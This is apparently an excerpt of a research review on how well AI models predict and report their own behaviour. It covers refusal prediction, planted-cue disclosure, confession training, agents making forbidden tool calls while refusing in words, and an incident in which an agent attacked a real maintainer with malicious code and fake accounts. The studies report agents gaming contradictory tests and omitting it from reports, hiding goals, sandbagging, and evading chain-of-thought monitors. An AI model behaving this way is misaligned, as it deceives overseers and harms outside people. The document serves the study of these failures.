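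Llama 3.1 405B resembles the second model. Its d′ of 3.29 was slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's (3.25), but with a c of −0.86, it had the lowest accuracy of the four models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest d′, at 2.40. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
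|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Refused 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Refused 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Refused 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

The high overall figures partly reflect easy requests. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for the middle level of harm and 57% for the level above it. If models always answer the two safest levels and always refuse the most harmful one, predicting refusal for only the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. The study doesn't compare the models' predictions with those of another model or a person, so it doesn't show that the models used any special knowledge of themselves.

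The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and the prediction question includes no rule for classifying such a reply. When only full refusals counted, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for these models and hardly at all for Llama, which moved ahead of GPT-5.2 (79.7% against 56.8%). Some of the wrong predictions may therefore reflect disagreement about what "refusal" means.

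### Why borderline requests are hard to predict

Accuracy fell sharply on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Part of this fall was unavoidable. If a model refuses two of the three wordings of a request, a single prediction for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. This is a version of the randomness ceiling in the earlier prediction tests. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% and 69.1%, about what such a fixed prediction would achieve. The two Claude models scored 75 to 79%, which suggests that they sometimes predicted correctly which wording they would refuse. They had only 32 to 38 borderline requests each, so this could be partly luck.

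Gondil also reports that almost no requests fell in the band from 40 to 60%, but this does not support Gondil's conclusion that refusal is rarely a toss-up. With three wordings per request, a model's refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the middle band would be nearly empty even if the model decided every case by flipping a coin. The number of borderline requests is better evidence. Nearly 90% of the 300 requests fell in one of the two outer bands for the Claude models, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, so behavior was mostly consistent.

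Because the study collected one response per wording, it can't separate the effect of wording from randomness, and other studies have found both. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models 20 times each, varying only the settings that control randomness. Between 18 and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received different labels in different runs. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, 5 to 12% did, partly because of errors by the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but no self-harm requests were. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, varied the wording instead and found that models reject some harmless requests while accepting close paraphrases of them.

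### Using confidence as a filter

If a model reports lower confidence when its predictions are less reliable, a developer can trust the confident ones and send the rest to a person. This worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. The overall figures imply that about 80% of the rest were right, so a reviewer who checked that 15% would find roughly two thirds of all the errors.

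The same filter lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.0% overall to 76.3% at the highest confidence. Llama used the highest confidence 79% of the time, so it must have been right in about 94% of the remaining cases. The filter barely improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 88.9% to 89.8%, and 80% of that model's errors came with the highest confidence. A developer therefore has to test the filter on each model before using it.

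The result for Sonnet 4.5 also does not show that the filter would work against jailbreaks. A model that fails to recognize a disguised harmful request might still be confident about how it will respond.

### An experiment that joins the two studies

The two studies' results are compatible because they test different statements on different inputs. Mittal tested general rules on requests the model hadn't seen when it stated the rules, and most of these requests were reworded to get past refusals. Gondil tested the model's predictions about a request it was shown, which wasn't written to get around its safety training. Gondil's better results could come from showing the model the request, from the absence of jailbreaks, or from both.

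In the closest existing work, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a given change to a prompt would change their response, using problems from mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. Even strong models missed simple cases. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answer from 623 to 622 in at least nine of ten runs, yet both had predicted no change. The researchers didn't ask models for general rules, so the study can't show whether a rule fails where a specific prediction succeeds.

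An experiment that could show this would combine the methods:

1. Ask each model for its rule in a category, with a description that matches the test requests, and let it answer "it depends".
2. In separate conversations, show it each request in plain and reworded form, and ask how likely it is to refuse.
3. Send each version at least ten times in fresh conversations. Larsen recommends ten samples when the randomness settings vary.
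4. Have judges who understand the language label the replies, with nonsense and blocks by outside filters counted separately. For agents, record actions too, because a refusal in words doesn't guarantee that the agent won't act.
5. Include harmless requests in the same wordings, so that blanket refusal lowers the score.
6. Compare the model's predictions with those of another model, and with a guess based only on how often the model refuses. Zeng and colleagues use a baseline of this second kind.

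If the model's stated rule is wrong about reworded requests but its predictions for specific requests are right, the rule is a poor summary of behavior the model can predict. A developer could then ask about individual requests instead. If both are wrong, the rewording has changed the model's behavior but not its predictions, and asking more specific questions won't help. If the predictions are wrong only for requests that the model answers inconsistently, the main problem is the inconsistent behavior.

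The prediction question has to contain the jailbreak, which could affect the model even when it is only quoted. The model might carry out the request instead of predicting its response, or refuse to predict. Researchers would need to report such replies separately, since dropping them would probably remove the hardest cases. They would also have to be careful about what they publish. Zeng and colleagues warn that a self-report that helps an auditor understand why a model refused can also help an attacker design a better jailbreak.

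## Tests in which the model has a reason to leave something out

Most of the tests so far gave models no incentive to misdescribe themselves. A model that has taken a forbidden shortcut is in a different position if its training rewarded reports of success. How much it discloses then depends on two factors:

share of influences disclosed = share the model can report × share of those it does report

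Without an incentive to misreport, the second factor may be close to 1. An incentive can lower it and leave the first unchanged.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough comparison between agents that had something to hide and agents that did not. Agents running on 44 model versions worked on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Those that followed the instructions mentioned the contradiction in about 83% of their final reports, while those that cheated to pass the tests mentioned it in about 51%. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, because the versions that cheated more also disclosed less. Newer versions seem to disclose more often. A cruder keyword count found disclosure in 54.6% of episodes for earlier versions and 87.2% for versions released from July 2026 onward, but it covered only episodes without cheating, in which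 the agent had nothing to hide.

### Three causes of omission

A model may be unable to report what influenced it. In an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), simple classifiers used a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would use a planted hint. They did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. Information about the influence is therefore present in the model early on, though this doesn't prove the model can put it into words.

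A model may also be able to report an influence but never have learned to mention it unprompted. Training for medical questions rewards a correct diagnosis, and perhaps a clear account of the symptoms, but not mentioning that the order of the options affected the answer. Such a model might well report the influence if asked.

Finally, training may have rewarded the omission. Developers in China train models to censor politically sensitive topics, and Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests. They occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. Training can also reward omissions unintentionally, for example if graders prefer reports that sound successful.

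Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass them all. Two Claude models never cheated. Five other models cheated in 467 episodes, mostly by changing their code to satisfy the faulty test. In 97% of these episodes, the agent recognized the contradiction in its reasoning, which largely rules out inability as an explanation for not reporting it. Only 30% of the reports to the user explained the contradiction clearly. In 34% of the episodes, the agent recognized the contradiction but either left it out of the report or presented the code as correct.

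Kimi K3 explained the contradiction clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. Gemini's reasoning always recognized the problem, so ignorance can't explain its silence. The experiment can't show whether its training had rewarded silence or merely failed to reward disclosure. In 35% of all cheating episodes, the agent's reasoning considered whether a grader or auditor would notice, which makes an incentive to omit the contradiction more plausible but doesn't prove that it caused the omission.

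### Planted cues

Researchers usually study omissions by planting a cue and checking whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. As in the experiments of Hase and Potts, the model answers each question with and without the cue. Here the cue points to a wrong option, and if the model switches to that option, the researchers conclude that it relied on the cue. A judge then checks whether the reasoning in these cases mentions the cue.

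The disclosure rate is the share of such switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. The rates in Young's own study were higher, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table shows the results by cue, averaged over all 12 models, with two ways of judging disclosure.

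| Cue | Switched to the cued answer | Disclosed (strict judge) | Disclosed (keywords first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a stolen answer key | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer that an automatic grader expects | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |

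The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method, a phrase search, counts a text as disclosing the cue if it contains a telling phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and consults three judge models only if it finds none. Young concludes that models disclose social pressure least often, meaning the professor's opinion and their own earlier answer, and that rankings are stable across the two methods. The table contradicts the claim about rankings. The professor's opinion has the second-lowest disclosure rate with the strict judge and the highest with the phrase search, presumably because models often mention the professor without saying that the opinion determined their answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with the strict judge and first with the phrase search.

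Disclosure rates depend on the test as well as the model. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the original. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

Some switches may also be accidental. The sixth cue only moved the wrong option to first place, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If about as many chance switches occurred with the cue about an earlier answer, they would make up over a quarter of its 650 switches. The disclosure rate among the switches that cue actually caused would then be about 50% instead of 35.5%, still the lowest in that column.

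With the strict judge, models most often acknowledged cues that involve breaking rules, which a person would have reason to hide. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to flag ethical violations. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A person's reasons for hiding something are therefore a poor guide to what a model will omit, which depends on what its training rewarded.

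A model's final answer may omit a cue that its reasoning acknowledges. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt only asked the model to choose an option, so the answers may have omitted the cue simply because they were brief. Either way, a user who sees only an answer that omits the cue would not know that the reasoning mentioned it.

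Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that leaves out a cue is not necessarily false. For instance, the cue could prompt a model to look for arguments in favor of an option, and those arguments could then persuade it. But someone who wants to predict the model's answer without the cue needs to know that the cue influenced it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning that made them exploit cues more often. According to Young, the models disclosed using the cues in under 2% of cases. A model can therefore learn to exploit a flaw without learning to mention it. This does not necessarily mean that the training taught the models to hide anything, since it rewarded outcomes.

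### Newer models and harder cues

One criticism of these tests is that newer models follow planted cues less often, which leaves few cases for measuring disclosure. If a model follows a cue on 5% of 500 questions, its disclosure rate is based on only 25 changed answers, some of which changed by chance.

The evidence for such a trend is mixed, so the criticism applies to particular models rather than to new models in general. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports tests of OLMo-3 at successive training stages. The share of answers that matched the cue fell from 19% after training on example responses to 15% after training on preferences between responses, and to 10% after reinforcement learning. About three in ten of the final version's matches would have occurred without the cue. But in Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B switched to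 the cued answer more often than the older QwQ-32B (44.6% against 36.8%), while DeepSeek's newer model did so less often than its older one.

Following cues less often also doesn't make a model more likely to acknowledge the ones it follows. In OLMo-3, the share of followed cues that the reasoning failed to acknowledge rose from 43% to 57% with preference training, and was 51% at the end of training. After the first stage, the model often said it was giving in, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After preference training, it more often presented the cued answer as its own conclusion. Evaluators are unlikely to prefer a response that admits to having no reason, so training may have unintentionally rewarded omission. Dhoot and colleagues also found no significant correlation between following cues and concealing them across their eleven models.

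Their main experiment compared easy cues with hard ones, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. An easy cue stated the wrong answer in the question's metadata. A hard cue had to be worked out. For example, with letters numbered from A = 0, the expression (X + D) mod 4 means the remainder when 23 + 3 is divided by 4, which is 2, or option C. The researchers measured

concealed following = share of cued answers given without acknowledging the cue − share of the same answers given with no cue present

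With easy cues, this ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With hard cues, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed hard cues fairly often, but almost always openly.

This fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues that a model must write out reasoning too long to do internally. But the test can't distinguish a model that can't use a hard cue silently from one that spells out the cue and then decides against using it. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it without writing. This openness is a habit that training could remove, since penalizing bad reasoning can teach models to hide that reasoning.

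### Influences that nobody planted

A planted cue tests disclosure of an influence that the researcher already knows about. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, search for unmentioned influences without naming them in advance. They had seven models decide on applications for jobs, loans and university places, and automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications, but not the tested model's decisions, and lists features that might matter, such as the formality of the writing.
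2. For each feature, a language model edits applications into pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature.
3. The tested model decides on both versions. If the feature has no effect, about as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other. The more features the program tests, the stronger the evidence it demands for each.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning wherever the decision flipped. The program discards the feature if more than 30% of these cases cite it as a reason.

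The remaining features systematically affect decisions, but the reasoning mostly leaves them out. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one version of the application and acceptable in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

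The search found unmentioned effects of gender in all three tasks, always favoring women, and of race or ethnicity, always favoring minorities. Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 points. The search also found influences that earlier studies had not covered, such as Spanish ability in hiring and English proficiency in lending. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the program detected it in 85% of cases, and it correctly discarded every bias that the model stated openly. A third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so individual findings are less certain than the overall pattern.

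Effects this small are hard to see in any single explanation, which may be why Mayne and colleagues found no sign that explanations misled more often when race or sex differed. They also make the 12.4% figure harder to interpret. By a rough calculation from the reported effect and its significance, about 220 of the 2,500 loan decisions flipped in favor of the minority religion and 130 flipped the other way. Many of the flips were therefore probably random, and in those cases religion had no influence that the reasoning could have left out. The study shows that the reasoning fails to reveal an average tendency, but it can't identify which individual explanations are false.

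The program also counts a denial as disclosure. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that wrote this and was influenced anyway would pass the filter, although its explanation would be more misleading than one that didn't mention the background. The search can also find only features that the first language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim that the omissions are deliberate, and inputs and outputs alone can't show which of the three causes is responsible.

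### Rewarding honest confessions

If training can reward omission, it might also reward disclosure. Hase and Potts rewarded models for disclosing cues in their written reasoning. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied the idea to a separate report in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a confession, in which it goes through its instructions, states whether it complied with each, and lists anything it is unsure about. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and also gets the reward for honesty.

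The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking this way in ordinary training environments, then tested it on misconduct that the confession training had not targeted. The tests covered inventing facts, exploiting flaws in grading, and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). A confession counted only if it described the specific misconduct, so admitting to an improper tone did not count if the model had sandbagged. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the share of missed misconduct as low. The model already confessed fairly well before the training and improved somewhat with it.

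Joglekar and colleagues examined the cases in which the model failed to confess and found no deliberate omissions. Either the model had misunderstood what it had done or the case was ambiguous. The same was true before confession training, so the training had little lying to correct in these tests and probably made the confessions more thorough instead. Consistent with this, the model became slightly more likely on some tests to confess to misconduct it had not committed.

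Another experiment comes closer to a real conflict. The model had to write lines with a set number of words, which a weak grader checked. During training the model learned to fool the grader, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so we don't know how much that training contributed.

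Rewarding confessions separately from answers removes one incentive to lie, because an admission no longer lowers the answer's reward. But a false claim of compliance still earns full reward whenever the judge can't detect it. Joglekar and colleagues rely on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy the judge, which is plausible for blatant misconduct but less so for subtle failures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends scoring reports separately from the work, but warns that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Confessions come from the same weights as the answers, as *Split Personality Training* points out, so habits learned in one could affect the other. And if developers use confessions to find unwanted behavior and train it away, a model that anticipates this has a reason not to confess.

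Instructions can also make confessions less honest. In a small reproduction with Qwen3-8B, confessions remained honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who likes confident answers or warned that failures would count against the model. But when the prompt instructed the model to claim full compliance, only about 3% of confessions about failed tasks were honest.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had more success getting a model to disclose a hidden goal despite such orders. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, wrongly in half of them, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They tested it on long tasks with a second goal, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more, and the prompt told it to keep this goal confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied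 having a hidden goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. When there was no hidden goal, the trained model claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

The step from trivia to secret goals is a large distribution shift, and the model had instructions to lie. It reported its goal whether or not it had achieved it. But the goal was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. The result doesn't show that a model would disclose a tendency it had acquired in training, which it might not be able to put into words. After the training, the model also pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

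Admissions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to traits such as inventing citations or promoting itself on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted misbehavior invented a specific, sinister-sounding goal whose details depended largely on the question. A confession is therefore weak evidence until an auditor knows how often a comparable model without the misbehavior gives the same one.

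## Agents whose words and actions differ

A chatbot produces only text, so when it refuses a harmful request, it usually does nothing further. An agent can also make tool calls, which are structured outputs that a surrounding program carries out, for instance by querying a database or sending a message. The same model writes both the text and the calls, but the software doesn't force them to agree. A refusal doesn't cancel a call the model has already made or prevent it from making another.

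Safety tests mostly look at text, as did the audits of stated refusal rules in chat. Relying on an agent to refuse harmful actions therefore means assuming that a rule tested on text also holds for actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites early evidence that it may not. A browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals when people had rewritten the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

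### Refusing in text after making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models as agents in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each agent had four or five mock tools, some of which returned sensitive records. In each field, seven scenarios included a request for forbidden data, most of them with a jailbreak, and two included a request for permitted data. The researchers varied the instructions and repeated each combination, which gave 17,420 usable runs. Their study is unrelated to the similarly titled one by Mahajan and colleagues.

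They count a run as a divergence, or GAP, if

GAP = the final reply refuses and reveals no planted personal data, and the agent attempted at least one forbidden call.

The instructions came in three versions. The neutral one described the agent's role and tools. The cautious one also told the agent to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and the eager one told it to call all relevant tools before responding. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent made a forbidden call, then the share in which it made the call while also refusing.

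| Model | Forbidden call: neutral | Forbidden call: cautious | Forbidden call: eager | GAP: neutral | GAP: cautious | GAP: eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
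| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

The GAP rates look low partly because the agents often didn't refuse at all. Looking only at runs with a refusal helps show how informative refusals are. With the eager instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). It attempted one in 84% of all runs, so a user could learn almost nothing about its actions from a refusal. Refusals by other models were more informative. Grok attempted a forbidden call in 34% of runs with a refusal, compared with 76% of all runs, and Claude did so in 7%, compared with 26%.

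The researchers scored only the reply after the last tool call, so the forbidden call always came before the refusal. This makes the refusals less contradictory than they may seem, because an agent could have opened the patient records, seen what they contained, and decided not to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that this explains most cases, since 167 of the 219 that remained under the cautious instructions involved only one forbidden call. But one call is enough to open the records and then decide against sharing them. The reply can still mislead, because a user who reads that the agent must follow data protection rules will assume that it did not open the records.

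The cautious instructions reduced forbidden calls in all six models, by 15 to 42 percentage points. Almost half of the remaining cases of divergence came from the legal scenarios, where talk of privilege and confidentiality often prompted a refusal in words. DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls under the eager instructions because, for unknown reasons, it made fewer calls of any kind. Claude's good results also came largely from avoiding tools. With the neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74% of runs. When agents used a tool, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

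An agent's written reasoning did not reliably predict its actions either. A keyword search classified 222 of 254 unsafe runs by Claude as cases in which it recognized the risk in its reasoning but acted anyway. The share is approximate because the search is crude. In one of these runs, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt and resolved not to help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle" the question of permission and requested four passwords and keys.

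### Proposed and executed actions

A tool call starts as a proposal, which a surrounding program can block. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that agents based on several leading models gave refusals that complied with policy but still proposed unsafe actions. Some of these proposals came after the refusal, so in those cases the agent wasn't just looking first and then declining. Blocking the actions did not necessarily stop the agents from proposing them. Yu and colleagues conclude that the absence of unsafe actions may depend on outside constraints rather than on consistent behavior by the model.

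Cartagena and Teixeira also found that agents attempted forbidden calls about as often after they added a program that blocked those calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. But with the neutral instructions, the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply after a forbidden call fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

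Auditors who count only executed actions would credit the model with the filter's work. The same model, with the same refusals, could then behave much worse for a customer who has no filter. Counting only proposals treats a blocked request as equal to a leaked patient record. Auditors need the proposals to check whether an agent's words describe the agent, and the executed actions to measure how much harm the whole system causes.

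### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found a more serious case in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. They had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

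In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the challenge, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. When another user publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, according to material from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog post. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports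 that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In its working notes, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In its first report, AISI could not determine whether the model believed this and acted on a factual mistake, or did not believe it and wrote notes that misdescribed the situation it was acting on.

### Replaying the attack with better information

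AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), draws on experiments described in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). The experiments tested what Mythos 5 would do if it had clear information that its target was a real person outside the exercise.

On a long task, the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model to read, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers had the work summarized just before the model submitted the malicious code. In the summary, they replaced wording that presented real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, and that an attack would affect real people.

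The researchers used each edited summary in two separate conversations. In one, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while another model without internet access invented the results of its tool calls. In the other, it answered direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and counted a run as an attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

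Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications, on average, before it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is probably above 89%.

Randomness can't explain this mismatch, because Mythos 5 behaved very consistently. At the highest level it attacked every time, so an observer could have predicted its actions without reading its answers. Predictions based on its stated judgment would usually have been wrong.

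A direct order reduced attacks much more than factual clarifications did. When the researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo its earlier actions, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That rate is troubling given the explicit prohibition, but it is far lower than with the 16 clarifications alone.

The experiment shows that the model's correct moral and factual judgments, given on request, were a poor guide to what it did during the task. It doesn't show that a self-prediction would have failed. The questions the researchers report were about harm, scope and whether the maintainer was real. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't ask the model to predict its own next step. If they had, Mythos 5 might have answered that the attack would harm someone and that it would continue the attack anyway.

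Models other than Mythos 5 also showed the mismatch. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, however, just three models showed a clear mismatch: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Disbelief, pressure and the test setup

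One alternative explanation is that Mythos 5 still believed the target was simulated, whatever it said in the separate conversation. This belief would have been correct in the replays, which the researchers had fully simulated. But only 9% of the replays included reasoning about whether the tool results were simulated, and the original target was real.

Mythos 5's beliefs also seem to have shifted during the attack. The researchers questioned it after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in one. An answer collected at the start of a task can therefore stop describing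 the model's view a few dozen turns later, even when the model has seen no good evidence for changing it.

Many of the model's reasons were also poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 pointed out in 90% of its answers that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. It took this as a sign of a staged target, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models from Anthropic used these arguments less often, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks whether or not the reasoning was sound, but acknowledge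 that their evidence for this is indirect.

Such reasoning is a problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their chains of thought. In an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as harmless. In other cases, a monitor would have had no stated judgment to check, since only 11 to 57% of the attacks in the replays, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the remaining attacks, the model may never have considered the question that the researchers asked it. The mismatch would then be more like a failure to apply knowledge that the model had than like hypocrisy.

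Task pressure probably also contributed. AISI reports that faulty instructions in some of the original runs led the agent to think the challenge had no solution within the rules, although it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. In the replays, the edited summary still contained the model's own plan, which included further attacks on the project among its next steps. The model therefore received the clarifications when it already had a plan in progress, which may be why giving it an order worked much better than giving it information.

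An inherited plan can't fully explain this behavior, though. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts at a different challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5 didn't try, the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or scope, so it might have attacked more often if that had been easier.

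Willison finds the original attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards. This is a fair criticism of the test, and AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior. But the safeguards are filters outside the model, so disabling them doesn't explain why the model's actions contradicted its own answers. The setup matters more for how far the result generalizes, because all these experiments involved difficult cybersecurity challenges and the researchers say they have no evidence about other kinds of work.

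The wording of instructions can also greatly change how an agent acts. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, studied ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had often attacked outsiders. When they added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked after concluding in its reasoning that the target was out of scope. It asked the user for permission in 82% of runs, always received the same automatic message telling it to use its best judgment, and treated this as permission in 44%. A supervisor therefore could not take the agent's request for permission as a sign that it would wait for a real answer.

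### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model acts as intended, in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The model may often have suspected a test without writing that down, or the question may have given it the idea.

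Anthropic's newer models expressed this suspicion far more often in the same scenarios. But considering the possibility is a weak criterion, because a model can mention it once and then dismiss it.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure based on the model's internal activity. As the forum writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores it from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared directly with AISI's 2% and 45% for Mythos 5, which come from a different test with different criteria.

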